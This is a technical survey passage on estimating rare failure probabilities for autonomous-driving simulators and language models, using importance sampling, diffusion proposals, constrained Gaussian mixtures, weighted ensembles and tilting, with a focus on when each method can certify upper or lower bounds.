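Deep-PrAE uses a solver to place its proposal. Most recent methods for driving simulators and language models instead train the proposal on sampled runs, and researchers evaluate them by comparing their estimates with a reference value from plain sampling. If the weights are exact, the estimate is unbiased and Markov's inequality turns it into a lower bound on $\mu$. An upper bound also requires a limit $B$ on the weight of every failing input, which training alone does not provide.

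### Disturbances that depend on the state

In a simulated flight or drive, something random happens at every time step, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error. The input $x$ is the whole sequence of these disturbances. With 200 steps and six disturbances per step it has 1,200 dimensions, which makes a single proposal for the whole sequence hard to fit. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, train a proposal for one step at a time. A neural network reads the current state $s_t$ and outputs the mean and covariance of a Gaussian, from which the sampler draws the next disturbance $x_t$. If $d(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the known density of the disturbance in that state, the weight of a run is

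$$L(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{d(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The simulator's own dynamics appear in both densities and cancel, so the weights are exact even though nobody has a formula for the simulator.

Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learned proposal and the ideal one, as in the cross-entropy method. That method estimates the divergence from weighted samples, and the estimate becomes very noisy for long sequences. Delecki and colleagues instead keep a set of trajectories and repeatedly try to replace each one with a new draw from the current proposal. They accept the replacement with probability $\min(1, w'/w)$, where $w$ and $w'$ are the weights of the old and new trajectories, each multiplied by a smooth score that rises from 0 to 1 around the failure threshold. Nearly all early trajectories are safe and would score zero without the smoothing. They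 then train the network to imitate the set.

The smoothing affects only the training. The final estimate averages the ordinary weighted outputs of all the runs, and it is unbiased because the sampler fixes each proposal before drawing from it.

They tested the method on four systems, with 50,000 runs per estimate and ten repeats, and took the true values from ten million plain runs. The figures below are the average relative error and its spread over the repeats.

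| Method | Pendulum | Car at a crosswalk | Aircraft collision avoidance | F-16 ground avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True $\mu$ | $1.96 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5.90 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.23 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6.59 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Plain sampling | −39% ± 99% | 15% ± 36% | 30% ± 55% | 39% ± 88% |
| Cross-entropy | −54% ± 5% | −22% ± 11% | −18% ± 50% | 63% ± 175% |
| Reinforcement learning | −41% ± 28% | −26% ± 55% | −91% ± 10% | −91% ± 45% |
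| State-dependent proposal | −4% ± 6% | −2% ± 13% | −5% ± 27% | 6% ± 10% |

The reference values are uncertain by 4–7%, so the average errors in the last row are about as small as this test can detect.

The simulated pendulum can fall to either side. The cross-entropy proposal, which ignores the state, pushed it only one way and missed about half of the failure probability, yet its ten estimates agreed to within a few per cent. This is another example of a missed tail. The state-dependent proposal pushes the pendulum in whichever direction it already leans, so it reaches both sides with one Gaussian per state.

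These results do not give an upper bound, because nothing limits the weights. If the network's covariance is smaller than the true one in any direction, the likelihood ratio for a single step has no maximum. Even if the ratio never exceeds 1.1 at any step, the weight can reach $1.1^{200} \approx 2 \times 10^8$ after 200 steps.

A defensive mixture would limit the weights to $1/\alpha$ if the tester chooses between the learned proposal and the true distribution once per run. If the tester chooses again at every step, the limit is $(1/\alpha)^T$, which is $10^{20}$ for the 20-step pendulum with $\alpha = 0.1$. Either way, the guarantee is no better than with plain sampling. For the pendulum, 50,000 plain runs with one failure certify $\mu \le 9.5 \times 10^{-5}$ at 95% confidence, about five times the true value.

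### Diffusion models as proposals

A diffusion model generates data by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each of $K$ steps, using corrections computed by a neural network. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) trains one to generate sequences of disturbances that cause failures. The first training set consists of plain draws. In each round, the method samples new sequences, ranks them by how close they came to failure, tightens a threshold to the closest 30–50%, and retrains on the sequences that meet it. The model takes the desired closeness to failure as an extra input, which a tester can set to aim for sequences that cause failures.

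The retraining applies no weights to correct for earlier proposals, so nothing forces the generated failures to have the right relative frequencies. Reweighting them afterwards is also difficult. The density of a generated sequence $x_0$ is an integral over all the noise paths that could have led to it, and this integral has no closed form. A tester can avoid it by weighting the whole path:

$$L = \frac{p(x_0)\prod_{k=1}^{K} r(x_k \mid x_{k-1})}{N(x_K; 0, I)\prod_{k=1}^{K} q(x_{k-1} \mid x_k)}.$$

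Here $r$ is the fixed rule that adds noise during training, and $q$ is the learned rule that removes it. Every factor is a known Gaussian density except $p$, which is known by assumption. The mean over failing paths is exactly $\mu$, because the factors $r$ integrate to one. This would support a lower bound, but each weight is a product over $K$ steps and has no known maximum.

Delecki and colleagues instead measure how closely the generated failures resemble real ones and how much of the variety among real failures they cover. They obtain the real failures by plain sampling, which took two billion runs and 520 days of sampling time for a simulated lunar lander with $\mu = 5.6 \times 10^{-7}$. This comparison can reveal that the generated failures lack a group only if the sample of real failures contains that group.

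Their simplest problem has two standard normal inputs, and failure occurs when the first is at least 3 in absolute value and the second is at least 3. The exact failure probability is therefore $\mu = 2P(N(0,1) \ge 3)^2 \approx 3.6 \times 10^{-6}$. Their table gives the plain-sampling estimate as $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$, but the exponent is probably a misprint.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane, and the disturbance is an error in that vehicle's perceived position. Plain sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, while the diffusion model produced nine in 300. Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to search for likely failures, produced collisions in 94.6% of 300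 runs but tended to repeat a single pattern. The commercial planner is a much harder test than the Intelligent Driver Model, which controlled the car in the car-following test of Arief and colleagues and collided in 40% of runs with plain sampling.

These percentages are collision rates under each proposal, not estimates of $\mu$. Only the 2,000 plain runs certify an upper bound, $\mu \le 0.0015$ at 95% confidence.

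Even that figure depends on a noise model that Warner and colleagues specified rather than measured. The model's position error is Gaussian, with a standard deviation along the road of one metre plus 2% of the distance. They argue that a sensor that meets this specification makes no larger errors, so the truck should be at least as safe. This assumes that safety is monotonic in error size, and it also depends on how errors behave over time. Their score sums the log-probabilities of the individual steps, which treats the errors as independent. Under that model, an error that stays more than two standard deviations too high for 20 steps in a row has a probability of about $10^{-33}$. A sensor with the same spread but a constant error over those steps would produce such a run about 2% of the time.

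### Gaussian mixtures with finite variance

When a learned proposal is a mixture of Gaussians, its covariances determine whether the estimator's variance is finite. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* gives an example with no constraint on the covariance, where the input is standard normal and values above 4 are failures. The Gaussian closest to the ideal proposal in Kullback–Leibler divergence matches the mean and variance of the failing inputs, which are 4.23 and 0.047. The variance is this small because the failures cluster just above 4, and it makes the proposal's tail so thin that the estimator has infinite variance.

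The condition that prevents this follows from the second moment. Let the input be standard normal in $d$ dimensions, and let one component of the mixture be $N(m, S)$ with share $\alpha$. The mixture density is at least $\alpha N(x; m, S)$, so

$$E_q[Z^2] = \int_F \frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)}\,dx \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\int \frac{p(x)^2}{N(x; m, S)}\,dx.$$

Up to a constant factor, the last integrand is

$$\exp\!\left(-x^T\!\left(I - \tfrac{1}{2}S^{-1}\right)x - m^T S^{-1} x\right).$$

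This has a finite integral exactly when $I - \frac{1}{2}S^{-1}$ is positive definite, which means that $S$ exceeds $\frac{1}{2}I$ in every direction. For inputs with covariance $\Sigma$, the condition is $S \succ \frac{1}{2}\Sigma$. Only one component has to meet this condition, but the method imposes it on all of them because it is easy to enforce during training. The method writes each covariance as $\frac{1}{2}\Sigma$ plus a learned matrix, which must be strictly positive definite for the theorem to apply.

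A finite variance can still be enormous, which is why the paper warns against relying on it with a fixed number of runs. With one input, the integral has the closed form

$$\int \frac{p(x)^2}{N(x; m, \sigma^2)}\,dx = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2 - 1}}\;e^{m^2/(2\sigma^2 - 1)}.$$

Suppose failure means $|X| \ge 4$ and the proposal is $N(4, 0.51)$, which just meets the condition. The second moment is finite but about $10^{348}$, and nearly all of it comes from inputs around $-200$. A draw below $-4$ has probability $2 \times 10^{-29}$, so the samples will miss the negative failures and the estimate will settle at half the true value with a small standard error.

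A finite maximum weight takes a wider component still. When $S$ is below $\Sigma$ in some direction, the ratio of $p$ to that component grows without limit far out in that direction. When $S$ exceeds $\Sigma$ in every direction, the ratio is bounded everywhere, but its maximum over all inputs is at least 1. For a small $B$, the tester also needs to know where failures cannot be. For example, suppose a solver has proved that no failure lies within distance $\beta$ of the mean, and the mixture includes $N(0, \sigma^2 I)$ with share $\alpha$. Every failing input then satisfies

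$$L(x) \le \frac{\sigma^d}{\alpha}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\beta^2}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)\right).$$

With ten inputs, $\beta = 6$, $\sigma^2 = 3.6$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, this gives $B \approx 0.0027$, whatever the other components look like.

In the paper's experiments without the covariance constraint, the initial fitting stage returned a zero or non-finite estimate in all 20 repeats on four of seven problems. With the constraint, no run failed in this way. On one of these problems, with two inputs and $\mu = 4.79 \times 10^{-6}$, a constrained mixture had a relative error of 0.7% with 100,000 runs, compared with 7.5% for a defensive mixture containing 10% plain draws.

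The defensive mixture is the less accurate of the two, but its maximum weight is known to be 10. For a typical batch of its runs, the relative-entropy bound would give $\mu \le 3.2 \times 10^{-4}$, nearly 70 times the true value. Plain sampling with 100,000 runs and no failures gives a tighter certified bound, $\mu \le 3.0 \times 10^{-5}$.

Another problem is to estimate how often an image classifier's loss exceeds a threshold when its parameters are perturbed in 62 random directions. One constrained mixture gave estimates that varied by 0.7% between repeats but were about 5% away from the reference value. If that reference rests on 50 million plain runs, as the paper indicates, its uncertainty is about 2%. Either the reference is less accurate than that or the mixture misses a few per cent of the failures, and the agreement between repeats does not show which.

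The most accurate results on several problems came from an optional last stage that passes the mixture through a normalising flow, an invertible neural network with a computable density. The weights remain exact, but the finite-variance theorem no longer applies.

### Why language models have no dominating points

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of a text $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

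$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

and the model computes every factor. If the proposal also writes token by token, the weights are exact. In most studies the prompt is fixed, the model writes a random continuation, and a scoring program, often another neural network, decides whether the text counts as a failure.

Text lacks the geometry that dominating points depend on. There is no halfway point between two texts, so convexity has no meaning, and no half-space separates likely texts from unlikely ones. For Gaussian inputs, the importance weight falls at a known rate beyond the tangent plane, so a tester can bound the weight of failures that nobody has seen. No similar rule relates the weight of one failing text to that of another.

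A maximum weight exists if the proposal can produce every text that the model can, because there are finitely many texts of a given length. But there are about $10^{468}$ texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 48,262, and a proposal that halves the probability of every token in a failing text gives that text a weight of $2^{100} \approx 10^{30}$.

### Altered copies of the model

One natural proposal is a copy of the model altered to fail more often. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes a method by Angell and colleagues that makes such copies by activation steering, which changes the numbers inside the network as it runs. The importance weights are exact, so the estimate supports a lower bound, but an altered copy may rarely write some kinds of failing text.

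Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, measured how much a proposal can miss when the definition of failure changes. Using a small model trained on children's stories, they prepared two learned proposals for texts that scored at least 5 on a toxicity scale. One is the steered model, and the other comes from twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns to guide generation towards failures. They then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples. The reference comes from about a million plain texts.

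| Threshold | Reference | Steered model | Twisted Monte Carlo | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $4.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 4.5 | $6.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6.8 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 4 | $1.22 \times 10^{-4}$ | $7.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.21 \times 10^{-4}$ |
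| 3 | $2.89 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.21 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.13 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.85 \times 10^{-4}$ |

At a threshold of 3, both learned proposals give estimates about 60% too low. Liu and colleagues explain that an ideal proposal for the original event never produces the newly added texts, so the reused estimate is biased. The same bias would arise if a tester's scoring program missed some harmful texts that a better program later included.

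### Weighted ensembles

The last column of the table comes from a method that has no proposal. Liu and colleagues start $N$ texts, each with weight $1/N$, and let the original model extend them all. At each checkpoint, the algorithm sorts the partial texts into bins with similar prospects of failure, using the model's internal activations early on and the failure score later. It then resamples at random within each bin so that every occupied bin has about the same number of texts, and divides each bin's total weight equally among its texts. This tends to produce many copies of the texts more likely to fail, each with a small weight, and to drop many ordinary texts. The estimate is the total weight of the failing texts at the end. Liu and colleagues prove that it is unbiased for any choice of bins.

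This supports a lower bound and also, unusually, an upper one. If there are at most $M$ bins with at least $N/M$ texts each, no text ever weighs more than $b = M/N$. Multiply each text's weight by its probability of eventually failing, and let $V$ be the sum. $V$ starts at $\mu$, and no step changes its expected value. In each step, $V$ becomes a sum of independent non-negative terms of at most $b$. For such a term $Y$ and any $s > 0$,

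$$e^{-sY} \le 1 - (1 - e^{-sb})\,\frac{Y}{b},$$

and applying this backwards from the last step limits the chance that $V$ ends at zero. If no text fails after $J$ steps, counting extensions and resamplings separately, then with confidence $1-\delta$

$$\mu \le \frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{u_J}, \qquad u_1 = 1, \quad u_{j+1} = 1 - e^{-u_j}.$$

With ten bins and four extensions, $J = 7$ and $u_7 \approx 0.24$, so the bound is more than 40 times the bound from $N$ plain texts without a failure. The bound requires no assumptions about the failures, so it cannot improve on plain sampling, as the argument with two identical records implied.

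The gain in accuracy is modest too. For one story prompt with $\mu \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ and 14,336 texts per estimate, the best weighted ensemble had a standard deviation of about 160% of the reference value. Plain sampling would have about 240%, so the ensemble needs 2.2 times fewer runs for the same accuracy. Liu and colleagues report that average estimates differ from the reference by 1–4% for the better ensembles and 10–35% for the learned proposals. But the reference is based on only about 13 failures and is uncertain by 28%, so these differences mean little.

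A second test measured how often a larger model, with eight billion parameters, complied with harmful requests in three categories. In two of them, the reference probabilities were 2.6% and 3.8%, and plain sampling, also using 1,024 texts, would have been at least as accurate as the weighted ensemble. In the third, the reference probability was 0.25%, and the spread of the ensemble's estimates was less than half that of plain sampling.

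### Tilting the distribution of texts

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, return to exponential tilting, with a score $\varphi(x)$ for the whole text in place of the input itself. Their score is a readability index, and the question is how often a small children's-story model writes something very hard to read. The tilted distribution is

$$p_s(x) = \frac{e^{s\varphi(x)}\,p(x)}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = E_p\!\left[e^{s\varphi(X)}\right].$$

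If failure means $\varphi(x) \ge a$, every failing text has the weight

$$L(x) = Z(s)\,e^{-s\varphi(x)} \le Z(s)\,e^{-sa}.$$

This maximum weight applies to all failing texts, including those no one has generated, and requires no geometry. It exists because the same score defines both the proposal and the failure.

Nobody knows $Z(s)$, and texts with very high scores that no sample contains may account for most of it. Any upper bound on $Z(s)$ would bound the failure probability without further simulation, since $\mu \le Z(s)e^{-sa}$. Sampling from $p_s$ is also hard. Dorman and colleagues use transition path sampling, which cuts the current text at some point, has the model generate a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result so that in the long run the texts follow $p_s$. They do this for ten increasing values of $s$ in each direction and estimate all the constants $Z(s)$ together from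 the pooled samples.

The weights contain estimated constants and the chains have finite length, so the estimate is consistent but biased. Markov's inequality therefore does not give a lower bound, and the method does not support an upper bound either.

Plain sampling of about four million texts gave a reference for common scores but produced few or no texts in the tails. Dorman and colleagues compute 96% intervals for the tails by resampling their independent chains, and caution that the intervals should be interpreted as coverage probabilities only with care. Resampling cannot account for a group of texts that no chain has visited. Doubling the length of the chains changed some tail estimates by nearly their full value, so Dorman and colleagues regard these estimates as probably right in order of magnitude.

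Some of the least readable texts repeat one syllable dozens of times, and the model gives them a high probability even though they look nothing like its training data.

### Splitting inside the network

Parulekar and Liu study a different probability. They draw the prompt's tokens independently at random, have the model always pick its top-scoring next token, and count a failure when it picks one particular token. Their reference values come from $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random prompts for each of eight input distributions, and cover targets with probabilities from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$. At $10^{-9}$, the reference value is based on about four hits and is uncertain by 48%.

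Two earlier methods apply importance sampling directly to the prompts, with exact weights. For the rarest targets, they often find no prompt that produces the target and return zero. The estimator can still be unbiased, but an estimate of zero makes the lower bound from Markov's inequality zero too.

To avoid this, Parulekar and Liu move the search from prompts to the model's last-layer activations, which are continuous. They fit a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, to the activations that ordinary prompts produce. Multilevel splitting estimates the probability that a draw from this distribution leads to the target token, and the gradient of the fitted density guides its random steps. This removes most of the zeros, but even perfect sampling would give the target's probability under the fitted distribution, which may be above or below $\mu$. Some of the activations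 the search reaches may not correspond to any real prompt. Parulekar and Liu describe the method as empirical risk estimation, not certification.

The zeros also cause trouble when researchers compare methods, because common losses for small probabilities are infinite at an estimate of zero. For a true value $\mu$ and an estimate $\hat\mu$, Parulekar and Liu propose the loss

$$\mu^{\alpha-2}\int_{\mu}^{\hat\mu} \frac{t - \mu}{(t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt,$$

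where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive constant that keeps the loss finite at zero, and $\alpha$ is no longer a mixture share but sets the balance between errors in the two directions. The factor in front makes an error of a given ratio cost about the same however small $\mu$ is. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate ten times too low costs as much as one ten times too high. At $\alpha = 2$ it costs almost five times as much.

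The penalty for an estimate of zero depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. With $\alpha = 2$ and Parulekar and Liu's value of $\varepsilon = 3.3 \times 10^{-13}$, an estimate of zero at $\mu = 10^{-7}$ is penalized about 45,000 times as heavily as an estimate ten times too low, and halving $\varepsilon$ doubles this ratio. They report that their ranking of the methods stays the same over four orders of magnitude of $\varepsilon$.

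The ranking changes with $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1.5$, splitting beats the strongest earlier activation method on models with one and four layers and ties with it on a two-layer model. With $\alpha = 2$, the earlier method wins because it usually overestimates. It combines parts of different activations as if they were independent, which they are not. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but the method's estimates are not upper bounds, because it isn't guaranteed to overestimate for the next target.

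### What an upper bound would take

For a language model, $B$ must bound the weight of every failing text. A defensive mixture again gives no better guarantee than plain sampling, so a useful $B$ requires a proof about all failing texts.

For some failures, a list of tokens is enough. Suppose that every failing text contains a token from a known list, and that the software that draws the tokens never lets the total probability of the list exceed $h$ at any step. The proposal raises this total to $1/T$ at each of the $T$ steps until a listed token appears, and then follows the original model. Each step before the listed token multiplies the weight by at most $1/(1 - 1/T)$, and the listed token multiplies it by at most $hT$, so

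$$L(x) \le hT\left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\right)^{-(T-1)} \le e\,hT.$$

With $T = 100$ and $h = 10^{-8}$, the cap alone guarantees $\mu \le hT = 10^{-6}$. The maximum weight is about $2.7 \times 10^{-6}$, so 10,000 runs without a failure would lower the bound to $8.1 \times 10^{-10}$. No such list exists when a learned score of the whole text defines the failure, as in the toxicity tests.

With a score, the tester can bound the maximum weight under the tilted distribution from an upper bound on $Z(s)$. The tester could build up that upper bound in small steps, because $Z(s+\Delta)/Z(s)$ is the mean of $e^{\Delta\varphi(x)}$ over texts from $p_s$. If the score varies by at most $R$, a step of $\Delta = 1/R$ keeps $e^{\Delta\varphi(x)}$ within a factor of $e$, so a standard concentration inequality bounds each ratio with a moderate number of independent texts. The tester divides $\delta$ among the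 roughly $sR$ steps and the final estimate.

This procedure needs independent texts that follow each tilted distribution exactly, or with a proven bound on the error. Transition path sampling provides such texts only in the limit of infinitely long chains.
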